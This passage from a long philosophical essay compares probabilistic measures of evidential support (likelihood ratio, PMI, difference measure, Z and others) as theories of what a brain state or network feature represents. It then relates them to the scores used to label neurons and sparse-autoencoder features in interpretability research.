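Roche and Sober look for a purely probabilistic theory that solves both problems, a task they call "the hard problem". They start with eight theories, but two are equivalent because *e* raises the probability of *h* exactly when *h* raises the probability of *e*. The table lists the seven distinct theories.

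Their standard is lenient, because a theory needs to give the right answer on only one possible set of probabilities. It handles the disjunction problem if it selects X over both Y and "X or Y" on some set, and the distality problem if it selects the dog over both nearer and farther causes of the state on some set. Passing such a test is therefore only a small success, although failing it is serious. In the set used for the disjunction problem, *e* lowers the probability of Y, a distant fox, from 0.65 to 0.22, so Y was already a weak candidate for the state's content.

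They later define a harder version, in which *e* has to raise the probabilities of both X and Y. They apply it to only one measure, but its effect on the others is easy to work out. The middle column of the table gives the results.

| *h* is the content if and only if | Disjunction | Harder disjunction | Distality |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(h\|e) = 1 | no | no | no |
| P(e\|h) = 1 | yes | yes | no |
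| *e* raises the probability of *h* | yes | no | no |
| P(h\|e) is the highest | no | no | yes |
| P(e\|h) is the highest | yes | yes | no |
| P(h\|e) − P(h), or D, is the highest | yes | no | no |
| P(e\|h) − P(e) is the highest | yes | yes | no |

D passes the original test but fails the harder one, because it adds the scores of the parts. The likelihood passes both, as the dog and fox example shows. L, which isn't among the eight, also passes both, since it selects X when the state occurs in 20% of other cases. No theory in the table has a "yes" for both disjunction and distality.

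P(e) is the same for every candidate, so the theories in the fifth and last rows always assign the same content, although Roche and Sober count them as different.

They then combine two or more of the seven theories at a time. Requiring a content to meet all the chosen theories' conditions gives 120 hybrids, and requiring it to meet at least one gives another 120. Because one of the seven theories duplicates another, at most 114 of these hybrids are distinct. None of the hybrids solves both problems.

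Combining requirements into a hybrid theory can't help because a content that fails one requirement fails the combination. Any hybrid that requires a likelihood of 1, the highest likelihood or the highest D excludes the dog in every distality case. Any hybrid that requires the highest posterior excludes X in every disjunction case. The only remaining hybrid requires a posterior of 1 and an increase in probability, and it excludes X because X can't have a posterior of 1 if Y sometimes causes the state.

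A hybrid theory that accepts any content meeting at least one of several conditions accepts too much. In a distality case, the image has the highest likelihood and the highest D, and the state raises its probability, so a hybrid that includes any of these conditions accepts the image. One that includes the highest posterior accepts "X or Y". The remaining option is to require either a posterior of 1 or a likelihood of 1. This hybrid can't accept the dog without also accepting the image, because the dog can't have a likelihood of 1 and has a posterior of 1 only if the image does too.

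Roche and Sober also tried weaker versions of the theories, in which the condition is only sufficient or only necessary for being the content. A merely sufficient condition never excludes anything, while making the condition merely necessary leaves the pattern of successes and failures unchanged.

### How the highest posterior escapes

The highest posterior is the only entry in the table that handles distality. Roche and Sober show this with an invented set of probabilities for a chain of three causes. To make it concrete, we can say that an open gate lets in a dog, which produces a retinal image. Working out the other measures from their probabilities gives the following:

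| Candidate *h* | Base rate | P(e\|h) | P(e\|not-h) | Posterior | D | R | L | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open gate | 0.360 | 0.421 | 0.134 | 0.637 | 0.28 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 0.43 |
| dog | 0.252 | 0.636 | 0.103 | 0.676 | 0.42 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 0.57 |
| retinal image | 0.151 | 0.993 | 0.103 | 0.632 | 0.48 | 4.2 | 9.7 | 0.57 |

The dog has the highest posterior because it is more common than the image and is sometimes present when the state occurs without the image. This requires a fairly unreliable visual system, in which only 60% of dogs produce the image. Roche and Sober accept that there may be no realistic probabilities like this.

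The table is also a boundary case for their proof. The image never occurs without a dog, so P(e|not-h) is the same for the image and the dog, and the Weak Law of Likelihood doesn't apply because it requires a strict difference. D, R and L still rank the image first because it has the higher likelihood. Z ranks the two equally, so it doesn't make the dog the single best candidate either.

A referee suggested to Roche and Sober that choosing the content with the highest posterior might work well in real life, because a dog produces different images on different occasions. If a state is equally likely to follow any of ten images, for example, each image has a posterior of no more than 0.1, while the dog's may be 0.8. Roche and Sober reply that the disjunction "one or another of these images" may still have a higher posterior than the dog. The distality problem then returns, now with a disjunctive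 content, the kind that the highest-posterior rule handles worst.

### Correlation and averaged information

Roche and Sober next try measures from outside confirmation theory. The correlation coefficient, phi, handles the disjunction problem. In their example it is 0.51 for X and negative for both "X or Y" and Y. It also handles the harder version. In the dog and fox example, when the state occurs in 20% of other cases, phi is 0.39 for "dog" and 0.36 for "dog or distant fox". But phi satisfies the Weak Law of Likelihood, so using it makes the image the state's content rather than the dog.

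Averaged mutual information compares whole sets of possibilities, so Roche and Sober turn it into a theory with two steps. We first find the set that has the most mutual information with whether the state occurs, then select the member of that set with the highest PMI.

For the distality problem, they compare "dog or no dog" with "image or no image". By the data processing inequality, a state that depends on the dog only through the image can't carry more information about the dog than about the image. In the example with a 90% response to the image, the state carries an average of 0.34 bits about the image and 0.21 bits about the dog.

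For the disjunction problem, they compare a three-member set (dog, distant fox, neither) with a two-member set (dog or distant fox, neither). They report that the theory can handle this problem but leave out the proof, which is easy to supply because dividing a possibility more finely never lowers the average. If the state occurs in 5% of other cases, the finer set has 0.236 bits and the coarser one 0.211. PMI then selects "dog" from the finer set. But the result depends on which sets one allows. The set "dog or no dog" has only 0.173 bits, so if it replaced the three-member set, the coarser set would have the higher average and the content would be "dog or distant fox".

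Theories based on the average still have defenders. In *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, Heemskerk (2024) argues that some neuroscientists already assign contents this way without stating it as a theory. In this theory, the candidate contents are variables such as the distance between a person's eyes or the width of their mouth, and a neuron represents the one it shares the most mutual information with. Heemskerk reports the philosopher Nicholas Shea's worry that this may favour nearer properties over the ones that explain an animal's success. The list of candidates depends on what the system containing the neuron does, so the theory isn't purely probabilistic.

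### Squaring the probabilities

Since the Weak Law of Likelihood leads to the nearer cause, Roche and Sober look for a measure that breaks it. They find one by squaring the two probabilities in D:

P(h|e)² − P(h)²

This measure solves both original problems. In the disjunction problem, its value is 0.12 for X and negative for the alternatives. In the chain of three causes, it is highest for the dog, at 0.393, compared with 0.377 for the image and 0.277 for the gate.

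To see how it works, we can factor it:

P(h|e)² − P(h)² = D × [P(h|e) + P(h)]

The second factor is larger for candidates that are probable before and after the signal. The image has a higher D than the dog (0.48 against 0.42), but the dog is more probable, and its higher sum (0.93 against 0.78) puts it ahead.

Roche and Sober don't endorse the measure. They call it strange-looking and ask why one should square the probabilities rather than use the third or fourth power. Cubing them would also select the dog (0.293 against 0.249 for the image), and nothing about representation seems to favour squares or cubes. They also show that the squared measure fails the harder version of the disjunction problem.

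The proof in their last appendix is short, and it is correct. Since X and Y exclude each other, the probability of "X or Y" is the sum of their probabilities. Expanding the square of that sum gives:

score of "X or Y" = score of X + score of Y + 2 × [P(X|e) × P(Y|e) − P(X) × P(Y)]

If *e* raises the probabilities of both X and Y, all three terms on the right are positive, so "X or Y" always scores higher than X. In the dog and fox example, if the state occurs in 5% of other cases, the squared measure is 0.52 for "dog or fox" and 0.24 for "dog".

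The bonus that solves the distality problem makes the disjunction problem worse, because a disjunction is always more probable than its parts. No measure in this family, whatever its power, solves both the distality problem and the harder disjunction problem. With any power of 1 or more, adding Y to X increases the score whenever *e* raises the probabilities of both. With any positive power of 1 or less, the image scores higher than the dog whenever the conditions of the Weak Law of Likelihood hold, because the image then has both a higher D and a higher R. Powers below 1 give more weight to increases from a low starting point, so the image scores higher if it is rarer than the dog. If it is at least as common, its higher R is enough. Roche and Sober leave open whether some quite different measure could solve both problems, and compare their project to a research programme in biology that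 nobody should abandon because of a few unsolved cases.

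## Arguments for a single correct measure

Anyone who thinks that a state represents whatever it most strongly supports needs a reason to prefer one measure of support. Philosophers and information theorists have argued for PMI, L and Z, usually by listing requirements that any measure should meet and proving that only the one they prefer meets them all. Most of them were writing about evidence, so a requirement that is reasonable for evidence has to be checked again for representational content.

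### Milne's axioms

In *log[P(h/eb)/P(h/b)] Is the One True Measure of Confirmation* (1996), Milne sets out five requirements and argues that only the logarithm of R, which is PMI, meets all five. Slightly simplified, they are:

1. Support is positive if *e* raises the probability of *h*, negative if *e* lowers it and zero otherwise.
2. Support depends only on the probabilities of *e*, *h* and their combinations.
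3. For a fixed *h*, support never falls when P(e|h) rises and P(e) stays the same, or when P(e) falls and P(e|h) stays the same.
4. The support from successive signals combines in a regular way. For example, if a second signal exactly undoes the effect of the first, their amounts of support add up to zero.
5. If two hypotheses have the same likelihood, they get the same support.

Milne's result depends on the fifth requirement. Huber (2008), in *Milne's Argument for the Log-Ratio Measure*, points out that log L also meets the first four. D does too, since for a fixed *h* it rises with the posterior, and its values for successive signals add up. Huber then changes the fifth requirement so that two hypotheses get the same support if they have the same P(e|h) and the same P(e|not-h). With matching changes to the other requirements, Milne's own proof makes log L the one true measure. Huber suggests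 reading both proofs as descriptions. PMI compares P(e|h) with P(e), while log L compares it with P(e|not-h), and neither proof shows which comparison to make.

Milne presents the fifth requirement as a weak consequence of the Likelihood Principle, on which one needs only P(e|h1) and P(e|h2) to compare the bearing of *e* on two hypotheses. This is plausible for rivals such as two urns with different shares of black balls, but much less so for candidate contents, which often overlap. In the earlier example of beagles and mammals, the two labels would have to score the same, although only 3% of the active pictures showed beagles. I therefore expect people who label features to reject the fifth requirement, which is the only one that favours PMI over D and L.

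Fitelson's more technical objection is that Milne's proof assumes the measure's values fill a continuous interval, which a small set of propositions with fixed probabilities can't provide. Huber replies that a measure should apply to every possible assignment of probabilities, and there are uncountably many of those even for two propositions. That seems right for labels too, since the choice of measure shouldn't depend on whether a dataset has 10,000 pictures or 20,000. Huber leaves open whether it is reasonable to assume that the values form an interval.

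### Is PMI Shannon's measure for single outcomes?

Scarantino defends PMI by pointing out a mistake in Dretske's book. Dretske measured the information a signal carries about a state as the surprise of that state minus the average uncertainty that remains after the signal. That average is the same for every state, so the rarest state always scores highest. If the dataset included 50 parrots and none of them activated the dog feature, "parrot" would still score higher than "poodle".

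PMI avoids this because it depends on the posterior of the particular state. Scarantino adds that Shannon's mutual information is a weighted average of PMI, and that Bayesians already count the logarithm of R among the viable measures of confirmation. Scarantino states that the conclusion is provisional.

Being a viable confirmation measure gives PMI no advantage over D or L. Averaging to mutual information doesn't single it out either, because Dretske's measure has the same average. (The average surprise minus the average remaining uncertainty is one way to define mutual information.) There are even relevance measures with the right average that rank contents differently from PMI. One is:

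PMI + 30 × D / R

Both parts are positive exactly when the signal raises the probability of *h*. To average D / R, we weight it by P(h and e), which gives P(h) times the surplus. The surplus of dogs is +780 inputs when the main example's feature is active and −780 when it is inactive, so these terms cancel, as they do for any content. If every combination of signal and content occurs at least once, D / R therefore averages to zero, and the whole formula averages to Shannon's mutual information, as PMI does. But the formula scores "animal" at 7.0, "poodle" at 6.5, "dog" at 5.9 and "mammal" at 5.6, so it selects "animal" where PMI selects "poodle".

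I don't think anyone should use this formula. It only shows that we need some further reason to prefer PMI, such as simplicity or another axiom.

Scarantino's theory doesn't need PMI to select one state as the signal's content. It defines a signal's informational content as a complete list that gives the PMI and the posterior of every possible state. PMI may be a good unit for such a list even if it isn't the right way to choose a single entry from it, which is what Usher's theory does.

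### Splitting mutual information

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they ask how much information a single response carries. One answer is the average PMI over the possible contents, weighted by their posteriors. Another is the reduction in uncertainty, meaning the entropy of the contents before the response minus their entropy after it. For the main example's feature and its five basic states (poodle, other dog, other mammal, other animal and no animal), the two answers are far apart:

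| Response | Share of inputs | Average PMI (bits) | Reduction in uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | 1% | 4.15 | −0.47 |
| inactive | 99% | 0.003 | 0.050 |
| weighted average | | 0.045 | 0.045 |

The reduction is negative for the active feature because 80% of pictures contain no animal, which makes guessing fairly easy beforehand. Activity shifts probability towards dogs but also spreads it more evenly over the five states.

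Blachman (1968), in *The amount of information that y gives about X*, showed that no measure for a single value has all the desirable properties of Shannon's average. Requiring additivity leads to one form and requiring non-negativity leads to another, and Blachman thought the non-negative form more useful. DeWeese and Meister (1999), in *How to measure the information gained from one symbol*, criticised the form in common use, average PMI, because it isn't additive. According to *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010), they proved that the reduction in uncertainty is the only additive way to split mutual information, and that average PMI is the only one that is never negative.

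One can also ask which stimulus a neuron encodes best. Bezzi (2006), in *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus*, compares four definitions:

- *Surprise* is the average PMI between the stimulus and the responses to it.
- *Response predictability* (my name for DeWeese and Meister's measure) is how much knowing the stimulus reduces uncertainty about the response.
- *Stimulus-specific information*, which Daniel Butts proposed in 2003, is how much the responses to this stimulus reduce uncertainty about the stimulus, on average.
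- *Information density* is the mutual information between the response and whether this stimulus is present.

Only the first three average to the mutual information for the whole set of stimuli. Applied to our feature, they give these values in bits:

| State | Surprise | Response predictability | Stimulus-specific information | Information density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| poodle | 5.51 | −0.39 | −0.42 | 0.006 |
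| other dog | 1.54 | −0.87 | −0.14 | 0.034 |
| other mammal | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.04 | 0.0005 |
| other animal | 0.004 | 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.0006 |
| no animal | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.049 | 0.020 |

Surprise selects poodles, information density selects other dogs, and the remaining two measures select pictures without animals. The feature is almost always inactive when there is no animal, so its response to those pictures is easy to predict, but nobody can predict whether a given dog will activate it.

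Bezzi found a similar result in a model of a place cell, a neuron in a rat's hippocampus that fires when the rat is in a particular spot. The modeled cell fired at a variable rate in that spot and was silent everywhere else. Three of the definitions made the spot the most informative location, while response predictability made it the least. Even within one definition, the result can depend on the noise level. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) describes work by Butts and Mark Goldman in which the stimuli with the most stimulus-specific information changed with the noise level.

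Any weighted mixture of surprise and response predictability also averages to mutual information, so there are infinitely many ways to split mutual information, and Shannon's theory doesn't determine which one to use. Bezzi concludes that there is no unique definition and that researchers should choose according to the aspect of neural coding they want to study.

### Weight of evidence and rebalanced datasets

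The statistician I. J. Good called log L the *weight of evidence*. A simple argument for L has two premises. First, the strength of support depends only on how often the signal occurs when *h* is true and how often when *h* is false. Second, adding an irrelevant event to the signal, such as a coin landing heads, doesn't change the strength of support. The coin halves both rates but leaves their ratio the same, so only the ratio can matter.

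The second premise is hard to deny, and D and R also satisfy it, because the coin changes neither the posterior nor the base rate. The second premise excludes N, because the coin would halve it. The first premise excludes D and R.

It also keeps L from depending on the proportion of dogs in the dataset. Suppose a researcher keeps all 2,000 dogs from the main example but only a random 2,000 of the other 98,000 pictures. The feature is still active on 40% of the dogs and, on average, 0.204% of the others.

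| | Original dataset | Balanced dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Posterior | 0.80 | 0.995 |
| D | 0.78 | 0.495 |
| R | 40 | 1.99 |
| Z | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| L | 196 | 196 |
| N | 0.398 | 0.398 |

This looks like a real advantage for content. What a feature represents presumably shouldn't depend on how many dogs somebody decided to photograph. (For an animal in its natural habitat the case is weaker, since how common dogs are is a fact about its environment and not a choice somebody made.)

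But rebalancing leaves L unchanged only for the content used to rebalance, here "dog". In the new dataset, L rises from 141 to 362 for "mammal" and from 76 to 543 for "animal", and falls from 99 to 5 for "poodle". Most of the remaining animals are dogs, so the feature is now active on 34% of animals instead of 4.75%, and L now selects "animal".

The researcher could instead build a separate balanced dataset for each candidate. The four L values would not change, but every candidate would have a base rate of one half, so D, R and Z would rank the candidates exactly as L does. D, for example, would equal L / (L + 1) − 1/2, which increases with L. So anyone who uses a separate balanced test set for each concept has in effect chosen L, whichever of these four measures they report.

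### Independent and successive signals

Fitelson's argument for L concerns independent evidence. Suppose two features are each active on 40% of dog pictures and 0.204% of other pictures, and that they activate independently within each group. Learning that one feature is active raises the probability of a dog from 2% to 80%, and learning that the other is also active raises it to 99.87%.

| Measure | First feature | Second feature |
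|---|---|---|
| D | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| PMI (bits) | 5.32 | 0.32 |
| log L (bits) | 7.61 | 7.61 |

Fitelson thinks that a second, independent piece of evidence should count for as much as it would have alone, and log L has this property. A defender of D can reply that the second feature changes the probability less. Both positions seem fine to me, because they are about different quantities. But this argument is about two signals for one content. It might help someone divide credit for detecting dogs among several features, but not decide whether one of those features represents "dog" or "poodle".

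Additivity over successive signals is a weaker requirement, since it allows the second signal's support to depend on the first. D, log R and log L all meet it, even when the signals aren't independent. Z doesn't, but if both signals raise the probability, the values of 1 − Z multiply, so their logarithms add. For example, if the probability of a dog goes from 2% to 80% and then to 96%, 1 − Z is 0.204 for the first step, 0.2 for the second and 0.041, their product, for the two together.

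N can't be repaired in this way. If two independent features are each active on 50% of dog pictures and 10% of other pictures, each has an N of 0.4. Two independent features that are each active on 90% of dog pictures and 50% of other pictures also have an N of 0.4 each. But the N for both features being active together is 0.24 for the first pair and 0.56 for the second, so it can't be calculated from the individual N values alone. S has the same problem. Additivity therefore counts against N and S but gives no reason to choose among PMI, D and L.

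### The aircraft and the gliders

José Zalabardo argued for L in 2009 with three requirements, which Roche examines. The first comes from an example by George Schlesinger. An inspection raises the per-flight crash probability for a type of aircraft from one in a billion to 1%, while bad weather raises a soldier's chance of dying in a glider landing from 26% to 27%. Zalabardo agrees with Schlesinger that the inspection provides much more support than the weather does. R and L are in the millions for the aircraft and barely above 1 for the glider, but D is almost exactly 0.01 for both.

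The second requirement is that, for a fixed hypothesis, evidence that produces a higher posterior gives more support. This excludes N. The third is that if two hypotheses have equal likelihoods, the one with the lower P(e|not-h) gets more support, even if the evidence for each is different. This excludes R.

David Glass and Mark McCartney noticed that the third requirement conflicts with the idea behind the first. Suppose one signal raises a probability from 2/3 to 76/77 and another from 1/10 to 19/25, with a likelihood of 0.95 in both cases. The second increase is much larger in relative terms, yet L is higher for the first (38) than for the second (28.5), as it must be under the third requirement. Glass and McCartney therefore restricted the requirement to hypotheses supported by the same evidence. Roche adds that the likelihoods must be above zero, because otherwise L is zero for both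 hypotheses.

Roche still rejects the argument if "support" means an increase in probability. Roche distinguishes four ways to make that phrase precise, each based on the distance between P(h|e) and another probability of *h*, and argues that L is inadequate on all four.

The restricted third requirement is reasonable for content, since it ranks "pet" above "dog" for the feature that is active on exactly the pets. The aircraft case seems less relevant, because someone looking for a label probably wouldn't choose a content that is false 99% of the time the feature is active, however rare that content was to begin with.

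The argument for L depends on the aircraft case, because D also meets the other two requirements. Z meets them too for contents whose probability the signal raises, which are the only contents that matter for labels.

### Equal steps in probability

Ordinal equivalence does not determine whether the difference between L's 196 for "dog" and its 141 for "mammal" is large. Vassend (2014), in *Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity*, asks which measure would let us compare such differences. Comparing them requires an interval scale, like degrees Celsius, on which a gap of 10 means the same everywhere.

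Probabilities are never exact, since slightly different data would have given slightly different numbers. Vassend argues that a small variation in the posterior should therefore change the score by the same amount wherever it occurs, and likewise for the base rate. The measure then depends on what counts as an equally small variation at different probabilities *p*:

| Size of a small variation at *p* | Resulting measure |
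|---|---|
| the same everywhere | D |
| proportional to *p* | log R |
| proportional to *p*(1 − *p*) | log L |

Vassend rejects the measure in the first row because a change of 0.05 is small at a probability of 0.5 but enormous at 0.00001. The second measure treats *h* and not-*h* differently, although uncertainty about one is equally uncertainty about the other. It can also push a probability above 1. The third avoids both problems and matches the variance of an observed frequency.

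I'm not convinced by the last point. Statisticians normally measure how far a frequency might be off by its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, and that is what appears in the confidence interval with which Vassend introduces the problem. With steps proportional to √[*p*(1 − *p*)], the same reasoning leads to a fourth measure:

2 arcsin √P(h|e) − 2 arcsin √P(h)

On this measure, "mammal" (2.00) scores higher than "dog" (1.93). Vassend could object that such steps take *p* above 1 when it is already very close to 1. But then the choice of measure rests on the mathematical requirement that *p* not exceed 1, not on how frequencies actually vary.

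Vassend concludes only that no measure other than log L could be an interval measure. The proof leaves open whether log L is itself an interval measure, and whether it is the true measure. This matters for claims that a feature supports "dog" far more than "mammal", but not for a theory that needs only to identify which content ranks highest.

### Proof as the limit of support

*Towards a Grammar of Bayesian Confirmation* starts its case for Z from the fact that no probability can exceed 1.

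Crupi and colleagues defend a condition similar to Logicality. It requires any hypothesis that the evidence entails to score higher than any that it doesn't entail, and any hypothesis that the evidence rules out to score lower than any that it doesn't rule out. Of the eight measures they collected, only L satisfies this condition. But as we saw, the other seven all become Z when divided by their largest possible values, and Z satisfies it too.

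To choose between L and Z, they use the symmetries of deductive logic. If *e* rules out *h*, then *h* rules out *e*, so they want negative support to be the same in both directions. An ace should count against a face card exactly as much as a face card counts against an ace. Entailment isn't symmetric, since a jack must be a face card but a face card needn't be a jack, so they want positive support to depend on the direction. Of the nine measures, only Z matches deductive logic on all seven symmetries they consider.

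The paper also tests the idea on fallible evidence. One device reports whether a card is an ace and another whether it is a face card, each with 95% accuracy. The reports "ace" and "face card" are then nearly incompatible. According to the paper, there is no reason why one should count more heavily against the other, but on L and D one does.

For content, the requirement first causes trouble when one candidate entails another, as "pet" entails "animal". L and Z tied the two for the feature that is active on exactly the pets, although another measure could meet the requirement and break that tie. But suppose the feature is active on all 1,000 pets and one wild animal, and inactive on the other 18,999 animals. Its activity then guarantees an animal but no longer quite guarantees a pet, so *every* measure that meets the requirement has to rank "animal" above "pet". D sensibly ranks "pet" higher,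 with 0.99 against 0.80 for "animal".

As a rule for content, rewarding certainty this strongly favours any label broad enough to have no exceptions.

### Should support be the same in both directions?

PMI gives the same value for what *e* indicates about *h* and what *h* indicates about *e*. Information theorists find this symmetry unremarkable, since it is why they call the information "mutual". Eells and Fitelson (2002), in *Symmetries and Asymmetries in Evidential Support*, count the symmetry against R as a measure of confirmation.

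Their example is a card drawn from a standard deck. Learning that the card is the seven of spades proves that it is black, but learning that it is black is only weak evidence that it is the seven of spades. D is 0.5 in the first direction and about 0.02 in the second, and L is infinite in the first and about 2 in the second. R is 2 in both, so it misses the difference. The example also counts against S and N, which imply that not drawing the seven of spades is as strong evidence against the card being black as drawing it is for the card being black. Of the measures they discuss, only D and L avoid both problems.

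Swapping *e* and *h* can change only the amount of support, because *e* raises the probability of *h* exactly when *h* raises the probability of *e*. Molnar (2026) discusses this equivalence in *On the symmetry of evidential support*.

PMI's symmetry isn't a good reason to reject it. Representation does have a direction, since a feature may represent dogs without dogs representing the feature, but theories of content can get that direction elsewhere, for example by allowing only causes of the state as candidate contents. When we choose a label for one feature, we compare P(h|e) for different contents *h*, so we never have to ask how strongly a dog supports the feature's activity.

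Direction matters when we compare features. Suppose feature A is active on exactly the 2,000 dogs in the main example and feature B on exactly the 6,000 mammals. As an indicator of mammals, A gives no false alarms but misses two thirds of the mammals. As an indicator of dogs, B misses none, but two thirds of its activity is false alarms. R is 16.7 for both, while D is much higher for A (0.94 against 0.31). If misses and false alarms are equally bad in a detector, symmetry is a virtue here, whatever one concludes from the seven of spades example. Eells and Fitelson themselves allow that symmetry may be desirable in a measure of mutual dependence.

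But phi and the surplus are symmetric too, so symmetry doesn't favour PMI in particular. For the main example's feature, PMI selects "poodle", phi selects "dog" and the surplus selects "mammal".

### How people judge evidence

One could also ask which measure matches the way people think. In 2007, Katya Tentori and others published an experiment with two urns, one with 30 black and 10 white balls and the other with 15 black and 25 white. The experimenters secretly chose an urn at random. Each of 26 participants then saw ten balls drawn without replacement and judged, after each draw, how strongly it counted for or against each urn. Crupi and colleagues calculated how closely the participants' answers correlated with each measure:

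| Measure | First urn | Second urn |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| L, as (L − 1) / (L + 1) | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| N | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| R − 1 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| S | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| D | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Posterior | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Participants clearly weren't just reporting the posterior. Z did best, but it was only slightly better than L, and the difference was not statistically reliable for the first urn.

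The gaps between measures also depend on draws that lowered a probability. Crupi and colleagues included a measure that equals Z whenever the probability rises and differs only when it falls. Its correlations were just 0.55 and 0.63, so Z's advantage over it comes entirely from evidence *against* an urn and is irrelevant to labels. The correlations also depend on the numerical form of each measure. R might have done better or worse as PMI, although both rank the evidence in the same order.

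Later work has mostly supported the general picture. Rusconi and colleagues describe L and Z as having both theoretical and empirical support. Mangiarulo, Pighin and colleagues (2021) use a version of L to model how people judge the impact of evidence. In *Judging the Probability of Hypotheses Versus the Impact of Evidence*, Tentori, Chater and Crupi (2016) found that people judge impact more accurately and more consistently over time than they judge posterior probability.

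However, these measures can fit people's judgements only up to a point. Tentori, Crupi and Osherson (2007) showed in *Determinants of confirmation* that those judgements sometimes depend on more than the probabilities. Their follow-up, *Second-order probability affects hypothesis confirmation*, found that this happens even when people compare evidence about a single subject, not only when they compare evidence about different subjects.

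I think these experiments show little about content. What a brain state or a feature represents doesn't depend on how people judge draws from urns. The results could still matter for communication, because someone who reads the label "dog" will draw conclusions from it, and it would be useful to know which ones. But the urns are the wrong test for that, because each had a prior probability of one half, and the measures disagree most about labels when the base rates differ enormously, as they do for poodles and animals.

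### Which requirements conflict

Some of these requirements can't hold together, so no further search will turn up a measure that meets them all:

| One requirement | A requirement that contradicts it | A case that shows the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Equal likelihoods mean equal support (Milne) | With equal likelihoods, the lower P(e\|not-h) wins (Glass and McCartney) | "dog" and "pet", for a feature active on exactly the pets |
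| Every entailed content gets the same maximum score | If P(e\|not-h) is equal, the higher likelihood wins | "animal" and "pet", for the same feature |
| Support is the same in both directions | Entailed hypotheses score above all others (Crupi and colleagues) | the seven of spades and a black card |
| A single response's share of mutual information is never negative | That share is additive | the active feature and its five basic states |

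The second row is close to the conflict Brössel found between Logicality and Continuity. For content, I'd keep the right-hand requirement in each of the first two rows. This excludes R, L and Z but leaves D, N and phi, which still give the main example's feature three different labels.

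## How labels for neurons and features are scored

Researchers who label neurons and features rarely start from arguments like these. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) point out in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that different papers use different scores, often without justifying the choice. Most of the common scores are measures from earlier sections under other names, so we can work out which labels each one favours.

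### Collecting examples and proposing labels

To label a feature, researchers collect inputs that activate it, propose labels, score each label against the feature's activity, and keep the best one. Network Dissection (2017), an early method, took its proposed labels from a fixed list of concepts that people had marked in a set of pictures. Newer methods let a language model write the labels.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a typical scoring method in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Their features come from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of feature directions, using only a few for each input. They record where each feature is active across 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For each feature, a language model reads 40 short passages that activate it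 and writes a label. A scoring model then uses the label to predict which passages in a new mix activate the feature.

The score serves the same purpose as the relevance measure, but it can only be used to choose among labels that somebody has proposed. If nobody proposes "poodle", it can't be selected, even using R. Often there is only one proposed label, so the score only rates it. In *DECODE*, a tool for checking such labels, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) collect three labels per feature from three language models, score each label in three ways and display the one with the highest average score.

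### Translating the scores

Oikarinen and colleagues write 18 scores in a common notation. Each score compares two lists, one showing the feature's activation on each input and the other showing whether the label is true of that input. If activations are either on or off, we can translate the scores directly. The table's last column gives the label that each score selects for the main example's feature, which is active on 1,000 of 100,000 pictures.

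| Score | With on-or-off activations | Ranks labels as | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| recall | P(h\|e) | the posterior | animal |
| precision | P(e\|h) | R and PMI | poodle |
| balanced accuracy | (1 + S) / 2 | D and S | mammal |
| inverse balanced accuracy | (1 + N) / 2 | N | poodle |
| mean activation difference | N | N | poodle |
| Pearson correlation | phi | phi | dog |
| F1, intersection over union | overlap of *e* and *h* | no relevance measure | dog |
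| accuracy | share of inputs where *e* and *h* agree | no relevance measure | poodle |

Powers uses the first two names the other way round. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the neuron's activity as the truth and the label as a prediction of it, so "recall" is the share of active inputs that the label covers, which is the posterior. Other researchers treat the concept as the truth and the neuron as its detector, and they call the same number precision. For the label "dog", the main example's feature has a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.40 under one convention, and the two values are swapped under the other. Oikarinen and colleagues call their choice arbitrary and warn that it leads to conflicting definitions across papers. Readers who see that a label has high precision should therefore check which measure the paper means, since one favours "animal" and the other "poodle".

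Balanced accuracy has the same problem. In their version, it averages the share of active inputs where the label is true and the share of inactive inputs where it is false:

[P(h|e) + P(not-h|not-e)] / 2 = [1 + P(h|e) − P(h|not-e)] / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

For a fixed feature, S and D rank labels in the same order, so this score is highest for "mammal". If we instead treat the concept as the ground truth, balanced accuracy equals (1 + N) / 2, which is highest for "poodle".

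The mean activation difference is the average activation where the label is true minus the average where it is false. If activations are 1 or 0, these averages are P(e|h) and P(e|not-h), and their difference is N. With graded activations the two scores in the table are still related in the same way:

correlation = mean activation difference × √[P(h) × P(not-h)] / (standard deviation of the activations)

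The standard deviation is the same for every label, so only the square root can change their order. It reduces the bonus that the mean activation difference gives to rare contents. Using the full range of activations therefore doesn't eliminate the disagreement between N and phi.

### Why overlap isn't relevance

Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of inputs where *e* and *h* are both true by the number where at least one is. F1 is the harmonic mean of the posterior and the likelihood. The two measures always rank labels in the same order, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). In the main example, F1 is 0.53 for dog, 0.26 for mammal, 0.16 for poodle and 0.09 for animal.

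Neither is a relevance measure, because neither has a fixed neutral value. If the feature were active on 1,000 random pictures, F1 would be about 0.019 for "animal" and 0.002 for "poodle", although its activity would be unrelated to either. F1 can even give a higher score to a label that activity makes less likely than to one it makes more likely. Suppose half of all the pictures are outdoor scenes but only 400 of the 1,000 active ones are, and 5 of the 100 pictures of foxes activate the feature. Activity then lowers the probability of an outdoor scene from 50% to 40% and raises that of a fox from 0.1% to 0.5%, yet F1 is 0.016 for "outdoors" and 0.009 for "fox".

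This rarely matters for the best label, which normally overlaps with the feature far more than chance. When the feature and the label are both rare, phi is close to the geometric mean of the posterior and the likelihood, so it tends to behave like F1. For "dog", phi is 0.56 and F1 is 0.53.

Plain accuracy is a worse substitute. The label "dog" is wrong for 1,400 of the 100,000 pictures (200 active ones without a dog and 1,200 inactive ones with a dog), so its accuracy is 98.6%. A label that fits none of the pictures, such as "unicorn", is wrong only for the 1,000 active ones, so its accuracy is 99.0%.

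### MILAN and the weight on rarity

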